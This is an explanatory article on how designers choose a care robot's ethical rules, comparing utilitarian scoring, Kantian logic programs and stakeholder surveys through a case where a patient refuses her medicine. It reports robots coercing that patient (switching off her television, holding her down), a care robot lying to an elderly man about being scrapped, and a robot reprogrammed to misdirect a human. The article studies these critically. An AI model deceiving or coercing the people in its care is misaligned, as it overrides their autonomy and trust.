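# How to choose the ethical rules a robot follows: moral theory, machine learning or the people affected

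## What has to be decided before a robot can follow an ethical rule?

Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave acceptably towards people when nobody is supervising them. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and it covers ordinary software as well as robots, since a program that blocks a credit card or drives an underground train also makes decisions that can hurt someone. With robots the harm can be physical. A care robot, which helps an ill or elderly person in hospital or at home, may remind her to take her tablets, watch for falls and message her family. Sooner or later, two of its duties will conflict.

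Somebody has to decide beforehand what the robot will do in a given kind of situation. That decision has to be stated as a behavioural rule, which says what the robot must, may or must not do and is definite enough for an engineer to build in or an inspector to check. For example, "If the patient refuses a dose, ask once more, then record the refusal" is a behavioural rule, whether or not it is a good one, but "Respect the patient" is too vague to be one.

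A robot can follow an ethical rule without understanding it. The philosopher James Moor gave the cash machine as an example of an "implicit ethical agent": it handles money honestly because programmers made it count correctly, though it contains no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), is about explicit agents. But even a designer who wants only an implicit agent has to decide what behaviour to build in.

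### Obeying a rule and choosing it

Choosing which behavioural rules a robot should have, known as rule selection, is a separate task from getting the robot to obey them, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguished deciding what values to give a machine from finding out whether technology can implement them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) makes the same distinction and argues that the engineering would remain hard even if philosophers agreed about everything.

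Engineers can build much of what a robot needs to follow ethical rules without deciding which rules it should follow. Zhong and colleagues describe an experiment with a NAO, a small humanoid robot, whose controller proposes several possible actions. A simulation module, given the current state of the robot, the human and their surroundings, predicts what each action would lead to. An evaluation module then gives each predicted outcome a single score for desirability, and the robot performs the action with the best score. The scores were based on the three laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, but the same system could apply a much worse set of rules equally well.

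Mathematical proof does not remove the need to decide on a rule either. A model checker is a program that tests whether every possible run of a system meets a written specification. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that this assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.

Choosing a rule includes choosing its form. The simplest form is a prohibition, such as "never restrain the patient". Another form ties a response to a condition. Zhong and colleagues cite a decision tree for a car that begins by asking whether anything lies within 40 metres ahead and can lead, after further branches, to emergency braking. A third form ranks the available actions. In a home robot from 2017 that takes orders for food, each possible action gets a value between −5 and 5 under each of Asimov's laws (avoid harm, obey, protect yourself).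 The robot adds the values and picks the action with the highest total.

The form of the rules can change the robot's behaviour even when the principles stay the same. Suppose a diabetic asks that robot for cake. Serving it scores −2 for harm and 5 for obedience, refusing scores 2 and −5, and self-protection does not apply. Serving totals 3 and refusing totals −3, so the robot serves the cake. Asimov put his laws in strict order, with avoiding harm ahead of obedience, so a robot that followed that order would refuse.

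Designers also have to decide how strict a rule is. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a machine may never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch to pursue other goals. A constraint can be as specific as "Obey posted speed limits" or as abstract as "Never cause harm to a human being". Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that if the machine must always follow a rule, the rule has to include every exception, which makes it extremely long. A robot that works from constraints will behave inoffensively only in the kinds of situation its designers predicted.

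### The medicine-refusal case

Suppose a patient lives at home with a care robot. The robot brings her prescribed medicine at the right time, and she refuses it. Without it she will become ill. Depending on what the medicine is for, the illness could be anything from a passing nuisance to a severe psychiatric episode.

The robot can accept her refusal and do nothing, or it can ask again. It can log the refusal, or tell a relative she trusts or the doctor. If it is connected to the appliances in the house, it could switch off the television until she swallows the tablet, or keep a door shut. A strong enough robot could hold her down.

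In medical ethics, autonomy is a person's right to decide for herself, here about her own treatment. (Engineers also use the word for a robot's ability to work without supervision.) Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause or allow harm. If the robot does nothing, it may be allowing harm. If it nags, bargains or locks doors, it limits her autonomy, and if it tells the doctor, it reduces her privacy.

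Making the robot leave every hard decision to a human may not spare the designer these choices. Allen and colleagues raise that possibility and ask whether such a machine would still be autonomous enough. In the medicine-refusal case, handing over the decision does not avoid the conflict, because the robot would have to tell the human about the refusal. Doing nothing does not avoid it either, because a decision not to act also has a moral side, as Tolmeijer and colleagues observe.

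The field's most famous test case is very different. In a puzzle that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. Allen and colleagues open their article with this puzzle, and they think driverless trains make such dilemmas more likely. The puzzle shows well where moral theories disagree, but it is a poor test of methods for choosing a care robot's rules, partly because such dilemmas are rare.

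Tolmeijer and colleagues call runaway trolleys "exceedingly rare" in ordinary life, but the chapter *Artificial moral agents* lists questions that could come up in any week for a system that monitors someone at home, such as whether to alert relatives when the user has not moved for a while, and how long to wait first.

The bigger problem is that the trolley puzzle gives the robot information it would never have. There are exactly two options, their outcomes are certain, and they can be compared by counting deaths. Zhong and colleagues note that many researchers choose life-and-death examples to prevent ambiguity. The medicine-refusal case is ambiguous because nobody supplies a number for how bad a week of neck pain is compared with a humiliating argument over a pill. The options range from mild to brutal, the robot can try one and then another, and the patient may change her mind later.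 Nurses and relatives also deal with refusals regularly, so a proposed rule can be compared with what people already do.

### Where a rule can come from

A designer who needs a rule for this patient can look to moral theory, machine learning, or the views of the people the robot will affect.

According to utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, minus harm, for everyone it affects. Kantian deontology, named after Immanuel Kant, is based on duty instead of results. Under this theory, people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and never treat a person merely as a means to something else. The philosopher W. D. Ross recognized several duties, including keeping faith, gratitude, justice and beneficence (doing good). Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case.

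In 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four prima facie duties for medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Neither the patient's right to refuse nor the duty to keep her from harm automatically takes priority, so someone has to decide when each should give way.

Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005) gave the field the terms it still uses for the choice between theory and learning. A top-down approach derives the robot's behaviour from a moral theory or a set of general principles. Wallach (2007) writes in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that the theory "defines the control architecture" of the system. A bottom-up approach starts from examples, rewards or trial and error and lets the machine work out what is acceptable, much as a small child picks up manners from company. The machine learns rules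 this way, but it often produces only verdicts, with no statement of the rules that anyone could read. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a trade-off between top-down systems and systems that learn from examples. Top-down systems are predictable, but human moral knowledge is loosely worded, and a programmer may lose or distort some of it when translating it into code. Learning systems need consistently labelled examples, and they may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those examples.

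The third source has no obvious place in this vocabulary, and robot ethicists proposed it later as a complement to the other two. In this empirical approach, researchers present patients, families, carers, professionals or the public with concrete situations and robot actions, ask which actions they would permit, and write explicit stakeholder-derived rules wherever the answers agree. One advantage is that the answers are already about things a robot can do, such as phoning the doctor. Tolmeijer and colleagues name three difficulties for any system that relies on ordinary people's morality: whose values count, how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them.

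The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" each describe two things, why anyone should accept a rule and how the designers obtain it, so they don't form a single scale. Zhong and colleagues classify the source of a system's moral guidance separately from its method of reaching decisions. Sources and methods can be combined fairly freely.

| Example | What gives the rule its authority | How designers get the rule |
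|---|---|---|
| Jeremy, an advice program (2005) | Utilitarianism | Programmers write the theory as a calculation |
| A medical ethics program (2006) | The duties of medical ethics | A program infers a rule from example cases |
| A model of the public's choices in driving dilemmas (2018) | The public | A program learns from recorded choices |
| A survey about a care robot | Patients, families, carers | Researchers count the answers and write the rule |

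People who object to the driving model because a machine learned it are objecting to the technique, and a survey would satisfy them. People who think majorities shouldn't decide such things will object to the survey too. The old labels make it hard to distinguish these two objections. Even specialists have trouble classifying systems. Zhong and colleagues concede that reasonable people will classify the same technique differently, and their table lists a 2009 system by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee as both top-down and hybrid.

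Machine learning can also introduce a moral theory that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that putting numbers on outcomes fits naturally with consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions only by their results. If a team trains a care robot with ten points for every dose the patient takes and minus three for every complaint, the team has taken a position on how much the patient's autonomy is worth, probably without discussing it.

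### What researchers have built

Most existing machine ethics systems are top-down. In a survey published in December 2020, Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 systems, dating from 1994 to 2018, which they found by searching eight databases and following up related work. Hybrids made up a little under 25%, and about 10% relied purely on learning. Roughly half drew on a single type of moral theory, most often duty-based or consequentialist. About a quarter involved a real or simulated robot.

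These percentages are less certain than they look. The survey team sent its classifications to 45 researchers whose systems it covered. Eighteen replied, and twelve of them wanted changes, mostly minor.

There is even less evidence that the systems work. For over half of them, the developers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or an assurance that the results looked reasonable. The people affected also had almost no say. Tolmeijer and colleagues found barely any way to add societal preferences to the systems, and almost every system assumed that its user could not influence the output.

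By March 2025, when Zhong and colleagues published their survey, the balance had moved somewhat towards data. Their table of decision techniques has 32 entries under top-down, 12 under bottom-up and 8 under hybrid, but it lists representative work rather than all work, so the counts don't measure how common each approach is. Researchers can now learn from large collections of human judgements. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable car accidents, gathered over 40 million decisions, and SCRUPLES holds 32,000 real-life situations. Logic-based systems, the largest top-down group, still had few complete implementations in realistic settings. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) gives an updated survey of implementations.

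Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They found that the tests focus mainly on whether a model's answers match human judgements on carefully selected scenarios. Such a test treats the human answers as correct, so whoever designs it has already chosen some rules.

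## What rules does utilitarianism give a robot?

Act utilitarianism judges each action separately by its results, and it looks like the easiest moral theory to program because it is already a calculation. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who set it out in the late 18th century, called it "moral arithmetic". The programmer lists the actions open to the robot, the people each action would affect, and the good and bad effects on each person. Every effect gets three numbers: its probability, its intensity (negative for a harm) and its duration. The program multiplies the three and adds up the results:

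Total for an action = Σ (probability × intensity × duration), over every effect on every person

The right action is the one with the highest total. If two actions tie for first place, either is right.

James Gips's 1991 paper *Towards the Ethical Robot* lists four things a robot needs to apply utilitarianism: a description of the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to score the result. Only the scoring is a question of ethics. Gips wrote the score in a general form, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the well-being of person i and wᵢ is the weight that person carries. The program runs equally well with different weights. Utilitarians give everyone the same weight, an egoist would give himself 1 and everybody else 0, and a designer who worried about fairness could give extra weight to people who are badly off.

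### Jeremy and Utilibot

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe Jeremy, a program that does the utilitarian calculation for a user. The user types in an action and the name of each person it affects, then picks from a menu how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for that person and how likely it is. Jeremy converts the five levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three levels of likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each action, it multiplies each person's two numbers and adds the products, then displays the action with the highest total. The user can't enter duration separately, so they have to account for how long a pain lasts when choosing its level.

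The menu also limits how bad an outcome can score. Suppose an action will very likely leave one person in agony, which scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, and will very likely please three others somewhat, which scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The total is positive, so Jeremy would rank the action above doing nothing. This happens because the menu makes agony only twice as bad as a mild pleasure is good. Bentham's theory doesn't require that ratio, since a utilitarian can hold that agony is a thousand times as bad.

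Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same information, because people estimate instead of calculating, favour their friends and overlook options. The team still abandoned the theory because most ethicists believe it allows violations of individual rights. In the team's example, it permits killing one "unimportant person" to save five important ones.

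Utilibot is a more ambitious design, for a robot that cleans a house and monitors the health of the person living there. Cloos (2005) outlined it in *The Utilibot Project* but did not build it. The user would wear a monitor that sends her heart rhythm, blood pressure and temperature to the robot. A Bayesian network, a chart of causes and effects with a probability for each link, would estimate her health, such as the chance that she is having a stroke. A second would estimate household dangers, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor. A third would combine both estimates with the robot's possible tasks and give each outcome a value, from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs.

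The last component is a planner. It treats the situation as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the chance of moving from one to another after each action, and a reward for being in each state. Solving the model gives the robot a policy, the best action for every state. For example, the robot would mop the kitchen when its user was least likely to walk through, and would check that the stove was off after making tea.

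Cloos argued that vital signs keep the scale from being arbitrary, because values such as a blood pressure of 120/80 are facts about the human species. These facts fix the top of the scale but not the numbers below it. For example, he suggests −800 for a temperature of 104°F, which is nine-tenths of the way from ideal health to death, but no physiological fact determines that number. The scale also leaves out what the patient wants. If she refused her medicine, the first version of Utilibot would register the harm to her health, but it would register her anger only if her blood pressure rose. Cloos left pleasure and pain to a second version, and decisions involving a second person to a third version.

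### The medicine-refusal case in numbers

To apply the full formula to the patient who refuses her tablet, a designer has to supply numbers such as these fictional ones. Intensity runs from −10 to 10 per day. Without the tablet, the patient will probably have a week of painful illness, at −4 a day, and her daughter will spend the week looking after her, at −1 a day. If the illness were certain, it would subtract 7 × 5 = 35 points.

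If the robot accepts the refusal, the chance of illness is 80%, since she may still take the tablet on her own. If the robot asks again in an hour, the chance falls to 60%, and she is mildly annoyed (−1 for one day). If it switches off the television until she swallows the tablet, the chance falls to 20%, but the robot has overridden her wish, which she resents for two days. The designer first sets the harm of being overridden at −3 a day, then tries −8.

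| Robot's action | Expected harm from illness | Total, override at −3 a day | Total, override at −8 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −28 | −28 | −28 |
| Ask again in an hour | −21 | −22 | −22 |
| Switch off the television | −7 | −13 | −23 |

If a day of being overridden by the robot scores −3, the robot should switch off the television. If it scores −8, the robot should ask again. The recommendation changes at −7.5. The patient, the illness and every probability stay the same, so the recommendation depends entirely on whether a day of being overridden is slightly better than a day of illness or twice as bad. Utilitarianism does not supply that number, so a designer who already believes in respecting refusals will enter −8, get the answer she expected, and may think the theory produced it.

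This problem, called underspecification, affects more than one number. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) discusses numerous "free variables" in consequentialist theories, on which people's intuitions conflict. Gips had already asked whether to add up pleasure, happiness or something else, and who counts as a person. He also saw "a tremendous problem of measurement", because nobody knows how to predict well-being in units that can be added, or even compared, between individuals. Public health researchers publish disability weights, which rate how bad illnesses are, but a designer would still need a figure for the television.

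The calculation does have the advantage of responding to the stakes. If the tablet is a vitamin and missing it means one slightly tired day (−1, with no work for the daughter), accepting the refusal scores best, at −0.8, against −1.6 for asking again and −6.2 for switching off the television, even with the lower figure for overriding her. A fixed rule such as "always ask twice" would make the robot ask again anyway. Now suppose that the tablet prevents a month-long psychiatric episode at −9 a day, and that the daughter's burden stays at −1. The robot then switches off the television even if the designer puts the harm of overriding the patient at −10, the bottom of the scale, because the total is −80, against −181 for asking again. Some people will find that reasonable, but it means that a patient's refusal never settles the matter by itself, because a long enough illness will always outweigh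 it.

### Robots that predict what will happen

The probabilities in that example were invented, like the values, and a working robot would have to predict them. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, built robots that make such predictions in a much simpler setting. He recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that he thought ethical robots were impossible until 2014. He changed his mind when he realized that the simulators engineers already used to test robot code could run as part of a robot's control system and predict the results of its next move.

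*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) gives the example of a person who is about to walk into a hole. Each of the robot's possible actions is scored for the robot and for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 but the person scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in and score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed before she reaches the edge, and both score 4. When the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses what is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for her, which in this case is turning right.

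The experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Robot A, named after Asimov, could detect it. Robot H stood in for a human. It drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles but could not detect the hole. Every half second, a laptop connected to A simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 places A could go, assuming that H would keep to its course.

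With one proxy human, H, robot A kept H out of the hole in every run. A left its route and cut in front of H, which triggered H's collision avoidance and turned H away from the hole. A then resumed its own task.

The team then added a second proxy, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H and also heading for it. In 33 runs, A saved at least one proxy in about 58% and both in 9%. In the other 42% it saved neither, though it often had time to reach one. The two rescues scored about the same, and A recalculated every half second with no memory of its previous choice, so a small change in the scores could turn it from one proxy towards the other and back until both were in the hole. A's successes were largely luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so sometimes A detected one danger first and was already on its way when it detected the other.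 More accurate prediction would not necessarily have helped, because these small irregularities broke the tie.

In utilitarian terms, saving H and saving H2 were equally right and saving neither was the worst result available, so A was wrong to dither. It could have avoided this by tossing a coin and sticking to the result. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two but deliberately left it out, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That seems overcautious for two identical e-pucks, though it would be a fair worry if one of them stood for a child.

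In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) rebuilt the system on NAO robots in the experiment described earlier. They measured harm by the distance between the proxy human and a spot they had marked as dangerous. If the predicted safety score was 0.75 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, only the human's safety counted. Above that, the robot considered its orders and its own safety. The researchers chose some constants arbitrarily, but they report that other values gave similar results. To prevent needless switching, the system imposed a new action only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best.

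Winfield (2018) reports in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that a NAO robot with two proxies to save still changed course in three of five trials, and he calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". He writes that it ran the same code as in the one-proxy trials. If that code included the 0.2 margin, the margin was not enough to keep the robot on course, because it filters out small fluctuations in the scores but does not commit the robot to finishing a rescue.

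Another variation is closer to the medicine-refusal case. In some experiments the robot called out "danger!" to the proxy human. If the proxy answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let the proxy keep walking towards the danger. The predicted harm had not changed, so a utilitarian sum that counted only physical harm would still have favoured a rescue. The researchers had in effect written an exception for informed choice. A care robot might similarly explain what a tablet is for and then accept the patient's refusal.

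It is debatable how far these experiments test utilitarianism. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whose opinion appears in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), thought the e-puck robot was ethical in a limited sense, because it takes account of consequences and any plausible moral theory gives those some weight. She distinguished this from the much stronger claim that the robot can choose the right action all things considered. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, is more doubtful. She points out that the programmers set the robot's preferences in advance and that even its apparent hesitation came from its programming. She also describes a later experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield had a robot help a proxy human find the right one of two targets. They then reprogrammed the robot to compete with the proxy or misdirect the proxy, and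 the dishonest version was just as easy to build.

### How much of the future has to count?

Act utilitarianism counts every consequence, and Sharkey asks how a robot could foresee them all, or even recognize harm when it happens. Cloos reports an older version of the objection, that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every action for everyone affected for all time.

The number of possible action sequences grows quickly, even in Winfield's almost empty arena. His robot's calculations were manageable because they assumed that it would pursue one destination for the whole ten seconds. If it could choose again among 30 destinations every half second, there would be 30²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

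The usual reply is to limit the search, as people do. Vanderelst and Winfield cite research that best explained human choices by assuming that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time, and their robot never compared more than five destinations. A limited search worked well for the hole, because the robot could detect where the hole was and the harm was only a few seconds away.

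In the medicine example, the robot's choice depends on how far ahead it looks and which side effects it counts. Suppose that the harm of being overridden is again −3 a day and that the illness would begin the day after the missed dose. A robot that looks one day ahead predicts no illness. Accepting the refusal scores 0, asking again −1 and switching off the television −3, so it accepts. A robot that looks ahead to the end of the illness switches off the television. But if it also counts a 20% chance that the patient responds by hiding her tablets and is ill for another two weeks, that lowers the score for switching off the television by 14 × 5 × 0.2 = 14 points, to −27, so the robot should ask again.

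The list of options matters in the same way. Suppose a phone call to the daughter would reduce the chance of illness to 40% but subtract 3 points for the patient's lost privacy. The call scores −17, which beats every action in the last column of the table, but a robot cannot choose the call if its software never proposes it. Limiting the search makes the calculation possible, but whoever sets the limits chooses part of the robot's ethics.

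Cloos replies differently, arguing that the objection rests on confusing a standard of right action with a procedure for deciding. Under the standard, the right action is the one with the best results, whether or not anyone can identify it beforehand. The procedure is the method the robot uses to choose, and it can be much simpler. Utilibot's procedure is to maximize expected utility using the probabilities it has.

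This answers the objection that a utilitarian robot would have to know everything, but the designer must still show that the procedure usually picks actions that meet the standard. That was easy in the arena, where the researchers could count how many proxies ended up in the hole. For the care robot, it would require measuring how the patient's life went with and without the locked television, and nobody has those measurements. Prediction can also fail because a single fact is missing. Cloos lists a chewable aspirin among the "non-threatening" things Utilibot could give someone during a stroke. Aspirin can worsen strokes caused by bleeding, and a home robot has no brain scanner to identify them.

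His distinction also implies that the robot's procedure need not involve any calculation, since the procedure can differ from the standard. Cloos did not draw this conclusion. Kuipers, a computer scientist, describes rules and constraints as shortcuts for evaluating a situation fast enough to make decisions in real time. The philosopher Stenseke, who has studied the computational complexity of moral theories, describes a trade-off between finding the best action and finding one efficiently. A designer could therefore do the utilitarian calculation in advance, for each kind of medicine and with a doctor's estimates, and build in only the behavioural rule that came out best, such as "For this drug, ask once more after an hour, then record the refusal." The robot could decide without delay, and an inspector could read the rule. The designer would have time to consider side effects that a robot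 could not work out in half a second. She would still have to decide what value to give the patient's wish, but her choice would be written down, so other people could object to it.

Planning and prediction have improved since Winfield's first experiments. Monte Carlo tree search, which helped AlphaGo beat a world-class Go player in 2016, samples promising sequences of moves instead of trying them all, so a robot can look ahead even when there are as many as 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible sequences. Neural networks called world models can learn from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given movement. These methods help most where there is plenty of data and the outcome arrives quickly, as with a fall or a collision. There is much less data on how a particular woman will feel about her robot three months after it took away her television. Winfield wrote in July 2025 that no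 ethical robots existed in the real world and that none seemed likely for some years. Even with a perfect forecast that switching off the television would reduce her chance of illness to 20%, the designer would still have to decide whether to enter 3 or 8.

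## Can Kant's ethics be turned into rules a robot can apply?

A designer who follows Kant does not have to score the patient's resentment at losing her television as 3 or 8, because a Kantian verdict does not depend on how much she resents it. Kant, an 18th-century German philosopher, called his basic moral principle the categorical imperative and held that it binds every rational being, whatever that being wants. Two of his several wordings of it, the formula of universal law and the formula of humanity, have attracted programmers because each looks like a procedure that takes in an action and returns a verdict.

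### The universal-law test

Under Kant's formula of universal law, people may act only on maxims that they could will everyone to act on. A maxim is the principle a person takes herself to be following, and a complete one includes the circumstances, the act and the purpose. Kant's best-known example is the maxim of a false promise: "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay a loan, without meaning to, in order to get cash."

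The test is to state a maxim, imagine a world in which everyone acts on it, and look for a contradiction between acting on the maxim and living in that world. If everyone who was short of money made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop believing them, and the promises would no longer bring in money. The borrower's maxim, as a universal law, would destroy the trust she relies on, so the false promise is wrong. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, distinguishes this test from the Golden Rule. The result depends on whether the borrower can will such a world without contradicting herself, not on whether she would like to live in it.

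Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. On the logical reading, the act must become impossible when everyone does it. This test works for promises, which depend on a convention, but not for killing, which remains possible however many people kill. On the teleological reading, the universal law must conflict with a purpose rational beings have by nature, such as happiness, so someone first has to establish what those purposes are. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defended a practical reading, on which the act must no longer achieve its purpose when everyone does it. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, illustrates this reading with a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did that, her own mother might have killed her in infancy, so she could not count on being alive to sleep.

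Singh and Olson both adopt the practical reading. It covers both promises and killing, and it suits a computer because it replaces a question about right and wrong with one about cause and effect, namely whether an action would still work if everybody did it. Singh argues that answering this question takes less knowledge than a utilitarian calculation, since the maxim is the same whether it affects one person or a million. The maxim does stay the same, but the second step still requires predicting how a whole society would react.

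### Programs that run the test

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways a machine might apply the categorical imperative. Under "mere consistency", the machine deduces actions directly from facts. Under "commonsense practical reasoning", it uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, learning that a bird is a penguin cancels the conclusion that it flies. Under "coherency", the machine adjusts old claims that conflict with a new one it has accepted, as people do when they revise their beliefs. Powers did not work out any of the three in detail or write a program.

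Singh did both. The program represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), for circumstances, act and goal. It uses a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligation and permission, and it runs in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs and can search for them automatically. Singh added about 100 lines to an existing Isabelle version of the logic. The main definitions are these:

- A person wills the maxim (C, A, G) if she does A in every possible world where C holds.
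- The maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when she wills it.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it stops being effective when everyone wills it.
- If a maxim is not universalizable, it is prohibited.

Taken literally, the second definition is too strict for everyday life. For example, calling a doctor does not always protect a patient's health, and patients sometimes recover without a call.

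Singh also had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Applying the last definition to such maxims leads to inconsistency.

The program gives different verdicts on lies and jokes. Singh defined a lie as a falsehood whose purpose requires somebody to believe it, and assumed that if everyone utters a falsehood, nobody will believe it. From this, Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited. A joke may contain the same false sentence, but the program permits it because its purpose is to amuse, which doesn't require anyone to believe it.

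An old objection to Kant concerns a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argued that lying to him can pass the test. The murderer conceals his intentions and assumes that nobody has seen through him, so the lie would still work if everyone told it. Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible, but the proof uses only two of the six assumptions that Singh supplied: that the murderer is at the door and that his maxim is well formed. It doesn't use the assumptions about belief, on which Korsgaard's argument depends, as Singh acknowledges in a comment in the code.

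Singh then tested the program for eight properties that a Kantian system should have. For example, obligations should never contradict each other, and the system should be able to prohibit both false promises and killing. The program passed all eight tests. A formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, and the bare logic, without Kant's principle, passed none. But Singh used the tests while developing the program, and one of them is whether the system represents maxims in enough detail. The score shows that the program fits a particular reading of Kant, but gives no evidence of how a robot would behave in someone's home.

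Olson published a successor in April 2026. This logic starts from a few principles about willing: nobody wills a thing and its opposite, anyone who wills something also wills what follows from it, and anyone who acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of it. In the main example, Karli considers making a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. Olson supplies three facts:

1. Someone else also wants travel money.
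2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, then at least one person does. The third fact then implies that no lender believes any promise, and the second implies that Karli's promise will not get her the money. But in acting on her maxim, she wills that it will. She wills two contradictory outcomes, so the maxim is impermissible.

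The logic evaluates an act together with its purpose, so it treats a murderer and a surgeon differently even though both cut someone with a knife. If everyone cut willing patients to save their lives, the surgery would still save lives. A rule that prohibited harm would need a separate exception for surgeons.

But the third fact is much too strong, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere ends all lending. If a programmer added the true fact that somebody has made one, the logic would forbid honest borrowing too, since no promise would get anyone money. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional abuse, a point Powers made earlier, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

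Missing facts cause the opposite error. The logic permits a maxim unless it can derive a contradiction from it, so it would permit the false promise without the fact about lenders' trust. A care robot that has very little information about people would classify almost everything as permissible.

### The humanity formula as a causal model

The formula of humanity forbids treating anyone merely as a means and not also as an end. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment (2023)* explains that the false promise breaks this rule because it deceives the lender and forces him into a situation he has not consented to.

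Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned the formula into a check that a computer can run. The designer writes a small file listing the possible actions, their consequences and what causes what. The file also records whom each action or consequence affects, for better or worse, and which consequences are goals. A person is treated as an end if at least one goal benefits her and no goal harms her. She is treated as a means if the action, or something it causes, both affects her and helps cause a goal. The program permits an action if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end.

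In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everyone gains, but the program forbids the act because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. If the designer adds her happiness to the list of goals, the program permits the same act. Bob knows his own reasons, whereas a robot's goals, for this check, are whatever its designer entered.

Lindner and Bentzen also offer a stricter version, in which everyone the action directly affects counts as a means. The looser version permits diverting the runaway trolley, because the death on the branch line does nothing to save the other five people, but the stricter version forbids it, because the person on the branch line gains nothing. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice between the versions to the designer.

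Neither version protects the patient who refuses her tablet. Lindner and Bentzen's program permits Bob to amputate his leg to survive, because the harm serves a goal that benefits him. Suppose the robot switches off the patient's television to make her take the tablet. She resents this, but the goal is to protect her health. Because that goal benefits her and no goal harms her, the program permits the action. It would permit the robot to hold her down for the same reason. Unlike Bob, who chose his amputation, the patient did not choose this treatment, but the program ignores the difference because its model does not represent consent.

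A similar problem arises in an experiment from *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018). In its story, a care robot considers lying to an elderly man with a weak heart by telling him that someone will send it to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie is meant to benefit his health, so the humanity program would permit it. The universal-law test would forbid it, because if all care robots told such lies, their users would stop believing them. Kant regarded his formulas as versions of a single law, but these formalizations disagree about an ordinary lie. However, Lindner and Bentzen were trying only to show that Kant's ideas could be useful in machine ethics, not to interpret him correctly.

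In the experiment, 30 students discussed this story and three others with a robotic head and rated how much blame each robot deserved. Robots that made the utilitarian choice received the most blame, especially in everyday dilemmas. This is a modest reason to prefer rules to utilitarian calculation, but it doesn't support any particular set of rules.

The humanity check also permits Bob to ignore a drowning woman, since he is not using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, that the agent must choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Suppose the care robot's designer lists the daughter's free week as a goal of switching off the television. The robot then switches it off, because that benefits two people, while accepting the refusal benefits only the patient.

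### Two descriptions of one phone call

Suppose the patient says, "I'm not taking that, and don't tell anyone." The robot could phone her doctor. The designer has to state the maxim behind the call before checking whether the universal-law test allows it, and there are several ways to state it.

| Maxim | If everyone acted on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| When a patient refuses her medicine, I will tell her doctor, to protect her health | Doctors hear about refusals and can help | Permitted |
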